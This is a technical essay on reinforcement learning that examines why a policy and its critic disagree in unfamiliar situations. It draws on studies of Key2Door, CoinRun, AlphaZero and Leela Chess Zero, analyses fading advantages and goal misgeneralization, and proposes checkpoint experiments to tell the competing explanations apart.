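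A large negative advantage also doesn't necessarily carry much information about which action to take. In the first row, moving left without the key has an advantage of −0.657, almost as bad as moving right. Both advantages are low because the critic's value estimate was too high for an agent without the key. Only the 0.038 difference between them favors moving left. If the critic's input included the key, moving right would have an advantage of only −0.019 in that situation.

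The advantage of moving right with the key shrinks whichever critic the agent uses, so a policy that already moves right at location 6 soon gets very little further reinforcement for doing so. With a critic that sees the key, the advantage falls from 0.169 in the first row to 0.005 in the last. This part of Suau's explanation is therefore the more robust one.

### Raw action values, normalization and batch size

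Suau compared agents trained on advantages with agents trained on raw action values, using PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm. The experiments used Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, again with 10 random seeds. Both kinds of agent learned the training tasks, but in the test versions the agents trained on advantages did well and those trained on action values did poorly.

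The policies' features differed in the same way. Suau compared each policy's action probabilities with and without the key after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps, and found that the agents trained on advantages relied more on the key. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on action values largely ignored the signal after leaving the start, while those trained on advantages used it throughout the maze.

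Subtracting the critic's prediction doesn't change the average gradient, so the benefit has to come from training on finite batches. PPO used batches of 32 steps here. Even if every step in a batch came from location 6, the batch would have only a 9% chance of including a visit without the key when the policy takes the best action 80% of the time. In the other 91% of batches, training on action values reinforces moving right at full strength, and nothing in the batch offsets it. Larger batches improved the test results of agents trained on action values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

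Another possible explanation for the Frozen T-Maze results is that advantages helped mainly by preventing the misleading correlation from forming. Agents trained on action values settled on one path for each signal, while agents trained on advantages kept using various equally short routes. The latter agents' location therefore never became a reliable substitute for the signal, so they always had a reason to remember it. This explanation would fit the earlier findings that baselines make a policy less likely to commit early to whatever it happened to sample. It applies less well to Key2Door, which has only one efficient route.

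Normalizing the advantages removed the benefit, and the agents performed poorly in the test versions. Suau suspects that normalization, a common default in PPO, explains why PPO failed in the earlier study despite training on advantages.

Suau's explanation is that normalization removes the scaling effect in the theorem. This is true only across batches, because normalization divides all the advantages in a batch by the same number. If a batch contains both a rare mistake and many habitual steps, the mistake still counts for far more. But if a batch contains only habitual steps, normalization enlarges their tiny advantages until they are as big as those of an informative batch.

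Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments, since all three gridworlds were designed to produce policy confounding. The analysis assumes discrete states and actions, and the theorem requires Q estimates to come at least partly from observed returns, so that they reflect the agent's full situation. If a network estimated Q from the same limited features as V, the theorem would no longer hold in this form. Suau stresses that using advantages doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the features that determine reward.

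### When fading protects the policy

A misleading feature that appears late can take over a policy only if the policy keeps updating. We can estimate how much vanishing advantages slow this down by using a two-feature policy like the one in the wall and coin examples. Suppose the signal has a strength of 1 and location has a strength of 3. The policy first learns to use the signal while location is uninformative, and reaches a logit of 3, which gives the correct goal a probability of 95%. It then settles on one path per signal, so location and signal always agree.

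From then on, each update increases location's influence on the logit nine times as much as the signal's. Location catches up with the signal when the total logit reaches 6.75. If ice then moves the agent to the other path, the two features cancel out and the policy chooses a goal at random. Above 6.75, the policy chooses the wrong goal more often than the right one after such a move.

With the ordinary gradient and exact values, location takes 3.2 times as long to overtake the signal as the policy took to learn the signal. With normalized advantages the ratio is 0.6, because the updates shrink less as the policy becomes certain. If the two features were equally strong, they would grow at the same rate and the signal would always stay ahead.

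The model is too simple to explain everything that happened in the maze. Its weight on the signal never falls, whereas Suau and colleagues suggest that their agents may have forgotten the signal's importance while training repeatedly on the same trajectories. Noise and updates from other cells could cause such forgetting in a network with shared parameters, but this too would require large enough updates.

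A fading gradient can therefore preserve a mistake or prevent one, depending on what the policy relies on when it settles. In the corridor where the coin was always next to the wall, the policy had learned the proxy, and the fading gradient made that mistake hard to correct. In the Frozen T-Maze, the policy had learned the signal, and a fading gradient would have helped it keep using the signal.

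If an agent trained with ordinary PPO follows a proxy that it could have learned from its own settled behavior, a vanished gradient is only one possible explanation. Another is that normalization kept the updates large enough for the agent to learn the proxy late in training. Testing copies of the agent saved during training would help distinguish the two. In the Frozen T-Maze, performance on unfamiliar routes rose before it fell, whereas an agent stuck with an early proxy would never have done well on them.

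### What narrow data does to the critic

Under the hypothesis, the critic improves after the policy settles. But the critic trains on the same narrow data as the policy, so its training signal for using a feature can disappear too.

In Key2Door, this can happen quickly. With the policy in the first row of the table, location 6 is worth 0.83 with the key and 0.02 without it, and the agent lacks the key on 17% of its visits there. A critic that ignores the key at that location has a mean squared error of 0.092. With the policy that takes the best action 80% of the time, the values are 0.99 and 0.53, and the agent lacks the key on only 0.3% of visits, so ignoring the key gives an error of about 0.0006. The error the critic can remove by using the key therefore shrinks more than a hundredfold, even though the critic's update has no factor of p(1−p).

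In the Frozen T-Maze, a critic that predicts V(s) may stop using the signal before the policy does. While the agent still walks to whichever goal is nearer, the value of a cell beside the green goal is nearly 1 after a green signal and nearly −1 after a purple one. Once the agent uses the signal well, it would walk from that cell to the purple goal after a purple signal, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The cell's value then depends on the signal only through the penalty for those few extra steps, while the policy still has to use the signal to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1.

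If the critic also ignores the signal, it will predict success even when the ice has moved the agent to the wrong path. The policy and critic will disagree only if the critic still uses the signal after the policy has stopped using it.

Neither study of these gridworlds measured which of these happened. Both switched the signal or changed the key and recorded the effect on the policy's action probabilities, but not on the critic's predictions. Suau's theorem assumes that the critic's features are incomplete, so it can't show whether this is true of trained critics. The closest evidence is DQN's decline with a small buffer, which shows that a network trained to predict action values can learn these habits. But DQN has no separate policy, so it can't show whether a policy and a critic learn them at different times.

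An experiment on Atari games comes closer to isolating what a value network learns from a settled policy. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained a DQN agent partway, then froze a copy to generate all further data. A second copy, which started with identical weights, continued learning from this data. In one variant, the second copy learned only to predict the returns that the frozen agent obtained.

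The second copy's predictions became accurate for the actions that the frozen copy usually took, but they had large errors and were sometimes too high for the actions it seldom took. Although the second copy had started out playing as well as the frozen one, its performance collapsed when the researchers let it act on its own predictions. So continued learning from a fixed policy made the value network worse in the situations the policy avoided.

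Bootstrapped targets can't be the main cause, since the collapse also occurred when the network learned from observed returns. In related experiments, where the two agents learned side by side, mixing in 10% to 20% of data from the second agent's own play helped considerably, and an even mixture removed the problem. The second agent also performed as well as the first when it trained only its output layer and took all earlier layers from the first. However, Ostrovski and colleagues studied action values, and an actor-critic agent's V(s) doesn't have to rank actions. The result applies to such a critic only to the extent that its predictions for unvisited states are wrong in the same way.

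Similar errors appear in other kinds of value prediction. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a small network on the correct action values along trajectories. The network estimated values well when the trajectories came from a mediocre policy, but when they came from an expert, it extended the high values to actions outside the data. The targets were correct in both cases, so the poor estimates resulted from the expert data's narrow coverage. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. The model predicted future reward worst for action sequences the agent rarely took. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, possibly because the agent's behavior became more deterministic.

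Broader data can make a critic less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues added random steps to the buffer of a DQN agent that navigated between four rooms. The agent did slightly better on new levels, but its average value error across all states of the training levels went up. They attribute the higher error to inaccurate targets, since a bootstrapped target can depend on actions the agent has never tried. Explore-Go combined broad coverage with low value error and did better on new levels.

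A critic's values can still give some warning that the policy will fail. Lan and colleagues had SAC agents take over from other SAC agents and recorded the values that each agent's critic gave to its policy's chosen actions. For the humanoid robot, the average was about 590 in the agents' usual states, 305 in unfamiliar states where the policy went on to succeed and 103 in unfamiliar states where it went on to fail. But the values were also much too low in the unfamiliar states where the policy succeeded, so part of the drop reflects unfamiliarity alone. The test also doesn't show whether the critic would have given another action a higher value, so it can't establish that the critic disagreed with the policy.

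Errors in the critic can affect the policy in turn. *WCM* (2026) trained robot-control models with a critic and found that performance in unfamiliar situations declined late in training. Replacing the critic's prediction with zero improved performance in those situations, compared at a similar level of performance on the training distribution. *WCM* suggests that the critic had overfitted, but the comparison measures the policy's success, which is only indirect evidence of the critic's errors.

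The missing gridworld measurement would be simple to make. At each training checkpoint, one could switch the signal or remove the key and record how much the critic's prediction and the policy's probabilities change. If the critic's response disappeared before the policy's or at the same time, policy confounding would leave both unresponsive to the signal or key. If the critic's response outlasted the policy's, there would be a period when the critic's prediction could still reflect a wrong turn that the policy no longer corrected.

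## Measured disagreements between policy and critic in unfamiliar situations

Only a few studies have compared a policy with its own critic in unfamiliar situations, and they used different agents and different measures.

### Measures of disagreement

One method turns the critic's values into a second policy. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, applied it to AlphaZero, an agent that learns board games by playing against itself. They look one move ahead and give each legal move a probability that depends on the critic's value for the resulting position:

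π_v(a|s) = exp(V(s′_a)) / Σ exp(V(s′_b)), where the sum runs over all legal moves b

Here s′_a is the position after move a. They then compute the KL divergence between the agent's actual policy π and this value policy:

KL = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_v(a|s) )

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the actual policy favors moves to which the value policy gives low probability. In a game with rewards along the way, the formula needs r + γV(s′) in place of V(s′). Otherwise stepping onto the coin in the corridor would look worthless, because the episode ends there and there is no later reward for the critic to predict.

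This measure is flawed for testing the hypothesis because it rises as the policy becomes more certain, even if policy and critic rank the actions in the same order. Suppose the critic values stepping right at 0.21 more than stepping left, as in square 2 of the corridor. The value policy then steps right 55% of the time. The divergence is 0.14 for an agent that steps right 80% of the time and 0.54 for one that does so 99% of the time, although both agents favor the action their critics value more. Disagreement would therefore seem to grow in any agent whose policy becomes near-deterministic.

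A safer measure is how much value the policy gives up by the critic's own estimates:

shortfall = max over a of [r + γV(s′_a)] − Σ π(a|s) [r + γV(s′_a)]

In the same example, the shortfall drops from 0.042 to 0.002 as the policy becomes more certain. It stays large only if the policy is certain of an action that the critic rates lower than another.

Looking one step ahead works well in board games, where a single move can decide the outcome, but less well in a video game where each step moves the agent a few pixels. With a discount factor of 0.999, a one-step delay changes the correct value by 0.1%, a difference easily hidden by the critic's errors. The alternative is to record the critic's value along the agent's whole path and check whether the agent walks away from the point where that value peaks.

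Leaving the highest-valued state is a sign that policy and critic disagree only if there is no reward beyond it. With the 80% policy in the corridor, for example, square 3 has the highest value, 0.95, but the agent should leave it at once to take the coin.

### Why a gap need not be a difference in goals

V(s) predicts the return under the current policy, including that policy's future mistakes. A gap between policy and critic therefore does not by itself reflect conflicting goals. Even a perfectly accurate critic shows a shortfall of 0.042 for the 80% policy, because that policy has room to improve.

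The critic can also be wrong, especially about actions the policy rarely takes. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that SAC's critic overestimated the values of actions outside the training data even with a small entropy weight of 0.1. Layer normalization, a standard way of keeping a network's internal values in range, stops these estimates from diverging but doesn't fully correct them.

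A critic may also lack needed information. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* gives an example in which two environments have one state in common. The two actions there lead to outcomes worth 1 and 0.9 in the easy environment, and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the same action is best in both. A critic that can't distinguish the environments learns a value of about 0.6 for the shared state. Suppose an agent in the easy environment can go either to the shared state or to another state worth 0.7. The critic assigns a higher value to the other state, but a policy that goes to the shared state earns 1. The correct policy therefore disagrees with the critic, even though both were trained on the same reward.

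If the simulator allows it, an experimenter can test whether the policy or the critic is right by returning the agent to the state where they disagree, forcing the action the critic rates highest, letting the policy continue from there, and averaging the returns over many attempts. The critic's action is an improvement if this average is higher than the average return from the policy's own choice, and otherwise the critic was wrong.

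### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known disagreement comes from the 2022 experiments by Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels the coin was elsewhere, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

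To see what the critic responded to, the researchers compared the average values it gave to 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most influenced the value. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they caution that these maps can't rule out some influence from the coin.

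They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, about where the coin would have been in training. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and walked through it in all of them. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned one proxy, being at the wall, while the policy had learned another, moving right. They add that a mismatch like this could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

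They reason that a policy consistent with the critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it, but it is doubtful that such a policy would have stayed. During training, a high value at that spot meant that the agent was about to collect the coin, which it did by continuing to the right. So when the agent steps into the passable wall, it is doing what had always earned the reward that the critic predicts.

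The agent's behavior past the wall is better evidence. The agent received no reward there, and the critic's value estimate was lower than at the wall, yet the agent kept going right instead of turning back. It was moving toward states to which the critic assigned lower values than to others within reach. But training episodes ended at the coin, so neither the policy nor the critic was trained on states beyond the end wall.

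The critic was no better a guide than the policy. An agent that followed its critic would have stood beside a wall with no coin. The hypothesis is most interesting if the critic goes on to learn what the policy missed, but after 200 million training steps, the CoinRun critic still showed no measurable response to the coin. Every training level had the coin next to the wall, so nothing in the data would have led the critic to tell them apart.

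If anything, the policy may have responded to the coin more than the critic did. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, given that it would sometimes run into the coin by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than that, even when trained only on levels with the coin at the end.

### Did the policy's gradient fade in CoinRun?

Several details of the training setup make a faded gradient an unlikely cause of the CoinRun disagreement, though none of them excludes it.

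The critic's errors could keep changing the policy's features through the shared trunk. Training was also long. If PPO used each of the 200 million steps three times in minibatches of 2,048, as the published settings imply, the network received about 293,000 updates from Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0005. By the same rough calculation as for Garcin's agents, pure noise in the second half of training would have moved each parameter by about 0.19, nearly five times as far as it would have in Garcin's agents.

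It isn't clear that the policy was near-deterministic. Langosco and colleagues report no measure of entropy, but they used an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. On open ground, a step in the wrong direction wastes two steps and lowers a return of 10 by about 0.02. With two actions, the bonus would balance a gap of that size at a logit difference of 2, which gives the better action a probability of 88%. Next to an enemy, a wrong move can lose the full 10, and the bonus would have almost no effect. The agents trained on rescaled rewards, which changes these figures, but the contrast between safe and dangerous places should remain. The policy may well have been near-deterministic when it had to jump over an enemy and much less so on the flat ground before the end wall.

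Langosco and colleagues don't mention fading gradients. They suggest that the policy and critic have different inductive biases, an explanation that can be made more specific by considering what each had to compute in training. A policy that always moves right, jumping when necessary, collects nearly all the available reward. A critic can't do as well by predicting one value for every state, because the return depends on how far the agent has come. (Discounting accounts for only part of this. Being 100 steps from the coin lowers the correct value by about 10%, so any larger difference must reflect the chance of dying on the way or an error by the critic.) The critic therefore needs a sign of progress through the level, and the end wall is a good one, but the policy doesn't need it.

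On this account, policy and critic would differ as soon as each became competent. This fits the specialization that Garcin and colleagues found, but their agents had separate networks, so the finding only partly applies to CoinRun's shared trunk.

Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the training levels made misgeneralization much less common, and randomizing more levels reduced it further. These agents trained on the randomized levels from the beginning, before their policies became near-deterministic, so the result doesn't show that rare conflicts between the proxy and the goal can correct a policy that is already near-deterministic.

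### AlphaZero's value errors

In AlphaZero the disagreement often runs the other way, with a good policy and a bad critic.

AlphaZero has one network with two outputs, a policy and a value. Before each move, it runs a tree search over possible continuations. The policy output guides which moves the search explores, and the value output scores the positions it reaches. AlphaZero then picks its move according to how often the search visited each option. During training, the policy output learns to match those visit counts, and the value output learns to predict the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

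Grupen and colleagues began with Tic-Tac-Toe, which is small enough that every legal position can be checked. Their agents soon played optimally, yet many of the agents' value predictions were badly wrong, including some confident predictions of a loss in a won position. The errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited. In many cases the policy chose the winning move while the value output predicted a loss.

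For two larger games they searched for weak spots. They had a trained agent play 100,000 games against itself while forcing it to make the move it considered least promising, which led it into positions that it would normally avoid. They collected the endgame positions in which the squared error of the value prediction was above 1, where 4 is the largest error possible. They then tested a modified agent, called VISA-VIS, on the same positions:

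| | 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions collected | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Value error, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Value error, VISA-VIS | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Divergence, AlphaZero | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| Divergence, VISA-VIS | 0.327 | 0.425 |

During training, VISA-VIS sometimes chooses its move from the value policy π_v instead of the search results, so the value output has to be good enough to choose moves. It also adds a rotated, mirrored or color-swapped copy of each position to the training data, choosing the copy whose predicted value differs most from the original's. It learned 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe about as fast as AlphaZero did, and it learned Connect Four faster.

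The improvement is real but easy to overstate. The researchers chose these positions because AlphaZero had large errors on them, and almost any other agent would look better on such a set. This is less of a concern in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, where they required large errors from three separately trained agents. VISA-VIS's errors are also still large. On these positions it does worse than a value output that always predicted a draw, which would have an error of at most 1.

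The divergence can also be positive when the policy and the values agree completely. AlphaZero's values lie between −1 and 1, so the value policy can never be very certain. With seven legal moves, if one has a value of 1 (a sure win) and the other six have −1 (sure losses), the value policy puts only 55% of the probability on the winning move. A policy that always plays that move then has a divergence of 0.59.

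This may help explain an odd result from ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe. Grupen and colleagues trained one version of AlphaZero from random starting positions, so that it saw every position many times. Its values were very accurate, but its divergence was still high. They take this as proof that accurate values don't guarantee agreement. Part of the divergence could be the distance between a confident policy and a value policy that cannot be confident.

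Search hides these faults in normal play. Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), extends the study and finds that the policy output also has weaknesses and doesn't play optimally without search.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that AlphaZero's value output is the main influence on its moves. Replacing it with a random function makes the agent play almost randomly, whereas replacing the policy output with equal probabilities only somewhat weakens the agent. A wrong value in an unfamiliar state can therefore make AlphaZero lose a game. In an agent trained with PPO, by contrast, the critic has no effect on actions once training is over, so a wrong value doesn't change what the agent does in CoinRun.

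Vanishing advantages can't explain AlphaZero's disagreements, because its policy doesn't learn from advantages. It learns to imitate the search results, as a classifier learns from labels, and its gradient stays large when it is confidently wrong. Grupen and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the training objective, which rewards accurate moves and accurate values separately and never requires them to be consistent with each other. Policy and critic can therefore disagree without fading gradients. The AlphaZero results give little evidence about whether fading gradients are enough to cause disagreement.

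### Chess puzzles that the policy gets wrong

In one case, from a chess engine trained in the same way, the critic is usually right. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, playing without search. They read off which move the policy would choose if the computation stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but no longer did at the final one.

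The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". In 97.0% of them, the critic disagreed with the policy when tested one step ahead, giving a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the policy's move.

But the value output's estimate for the puzzle position itself is consistent with the policy's mistake. It gives a 21.6% chance of winning before the move and 63.0% after the correct one, so the critic's estimate doesn't account for the winning move until that move has been played.

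Looking one step ahead gives the critic an advantage, because it evaluates the result of each move while the policy must choose from the current position. This accounts for some of the gap between them, and it could produce a gap even between two networks with the same goal and the same features. The choice of puzzles also favors the critic. The researchers kept only puzzles in which the policy played the rest of the solution correctly after the first move, so the shared network handled these positions well once that move had been made.

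Sandmann and colleagues point to a learned preference for safe play as the cause. The solutions to forgotten puzzles usually involve a sacrifice, which the network tends to replace with a quiet move. When they shifted the network's internal activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

They also checked what the policy would have learned from these positions. The search used in training puts an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on the puzzles would have corrected the policy strongly. The positions most likely never came up. The policy kept its preference for safe moves because too few training positions required anything else, not because the updates had become too small to correct it. Gradient starvation could still have played a part, since a network that already gets ordinary positions right by playing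 safely receives little gradient from which to learn more about sacrifices, but this kind of fading also occurs in ordinary classifiers.

### Whether more training changes the outcome

None of these comparisons followed an agent across training checkpoints. The closest experiment, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the policy's behavior but not the critic's values.

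The paper uses simple gridworld versions of three environments from Langosco and colleagues. In one, a mouse looks for cheese, which lies on a dish in all but a few training levels, and touching either object ends the episode. The researchers trained PPO agents for up to 1.5 billion steps and tested them every 100 million steps on levels where the cheese and the dish were apart. When the two were apart in 0.1% of the training levels, the agents still headed for the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped doing so with further training. When the share was lower, further training had little effect.

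This is evidence against the policy permanently ceasing to change. The simple policy whose two features were a wall and a coin would have got worse for a very long time with ten times as many conflicts. The gridworld agents had many more features, and the researchers didn't measure entropy, so the agents' policies may never have become near-deterministic in the relevant states.

The share of conflicting levels that an agent needs varies widely between tasks. In the other two gridworlds, agents trained in the ordinary way kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the levels separated the proxy from the goal, five times the share that was enough in CoinRun. The share also depends on how prominent the proxy is. The mouse's input normally encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the researchers encoded both once, the agents were fairly robust even with very few conflicting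 levels. This would be expected if the stronger feature determines the policy's behavior, but that feature would probably affect a critic in the same way.

Brown and Young's agents, which were trained in two stages, raise a similar difficulty. When an agent still pursued blue objects after second-stage training on a red cross, its critic may also have assigned them a high value, because no blue objects appeared in that stage to correct it.

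Two studies tracked entropy along with performance in unfamiliar settings, but neither examined a critic. *Rogue-Gym* (2019) trained several versions of PPO on randomly generated dungeons. With 20 or 40 training dungeons, the version that scored best on new dungeons also had the highest or nearly the highest entropy during training. But another version had similar entropy and a clearly different score, so the paper concludes that something besides randomness must also matter. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on training language models to reason, describes a model's output as resistant to further updates once its entropy is near zero. It also links preventing early entropy collapse to better results outside the training distribution.

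Both findings fit the hypothesis, but they fit other explanations just as well. For example, a policy that stays random also collects more varied experience, which may keep it from learning misleading correlations.

### What the hypothesis predicts across checkpoints

No published study seems to have measured policy-critic disagreement and policy entropy together over the course of training. No one seems to have repeated the passable-wall test since 2022 either, although it would take little compute. Each of the original agents took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and the gridworld agents take under two hours. To measure both quantities, an experimenter could save copies of the agent throughout training and record each copy's entropy in familiar states and its shortfall in a fixed set of unfamiliar ones.

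If fading gradients cause the disagreement, the policy and critic should respond to the same features at first. The shortfall should grow only after the entropy has dropped, and it should grow because the critic's values change while the policy's choices stay the same. If the two disagree because they have different things to compute, the shortfall should be there as soon as the agent can finish a level.

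The hypothesis also predicts how long the delay should be. In the two-feature example, with a conflict in 1% of the critic's training states, a critic that starts out preferring the wall would come to prefer the coin after about 66 units of training, roughly four times as long as the policy took to become confident. The switch would take half as long with conflicts in 2% of states, and would never happen with none. A real network won't match these numbers, but the delay should still get shorter as conflicts become more common. It would be hard to explain the disagreement by fading if it appeared at the same time whatever the share of conflicts.

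Timing alone won't separate all the rivals, because several things change when a policy settles. The agent visits fewer kinds of state, so the critic's errors elsewhere can grow, and the policy may pick up a shortcut that works only on its usual routes. Forcing the critic's preferred action and measuring the return helps to tell these apart:

| Cause of the disagreement | When it should appear | Effect of following the critic |
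|---|---|---|
| Fading policy gradient | After entropy falls, as the critic improves | Higher return |
| Different things to compute | As soon as the agent is competent | Higher or lower |
| Critic's errors in unvisited states | Often after entropy falls, as visits narrow | No gain, or lower return |
| Shortcut learned late by the policy | After the policy settles, as its test performance declines | Higher return, if the critic hasn't learned the shortcut too |

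Testing earlier checkpoints of the policy in the unfamiliar states would distinguish the first row from the last, because they would do well there only if the policy learned its shortcut late.

A stronger entropy bonus would keep the policy's gradient from vanishing, but it would also widen the agent's experience, which should reduce critic errors and late shortcuts. A reduction in disagreement would therefore be compatible with three of the four rows, and would not show that fading was the cause.

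A sharper test would vary when agents meet CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. Two groups could train on the same number of these levels, one before its policy's entropy falls and the other only afterward. If the hypothesis is right, early exposure would correct both policy and critic, while late exposure would correct mainly the critic, so the two would disagree. If the late group's policies turned toward the coin about as quickly as the early group's, the gradient had not faded enough to slow the correction.

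A control run would show whether the policy's late updates make any difference. Once entropy becomes low, the experimenter would copy the agent, freeze the policy in one copy while its critic keeps training, and train the other copy normally. The policy and critic would need separate networks, because with a shared trunk the critic's updates also change the policy. If the policy's gradient has faded, the disagreement between policy and critic should develop in almost the same way in both copies. If the normal copy's policy drifts away from the frozen one in unfamiliar states, its late updates were still changing its behavior, whether they carried a signal or only noise.
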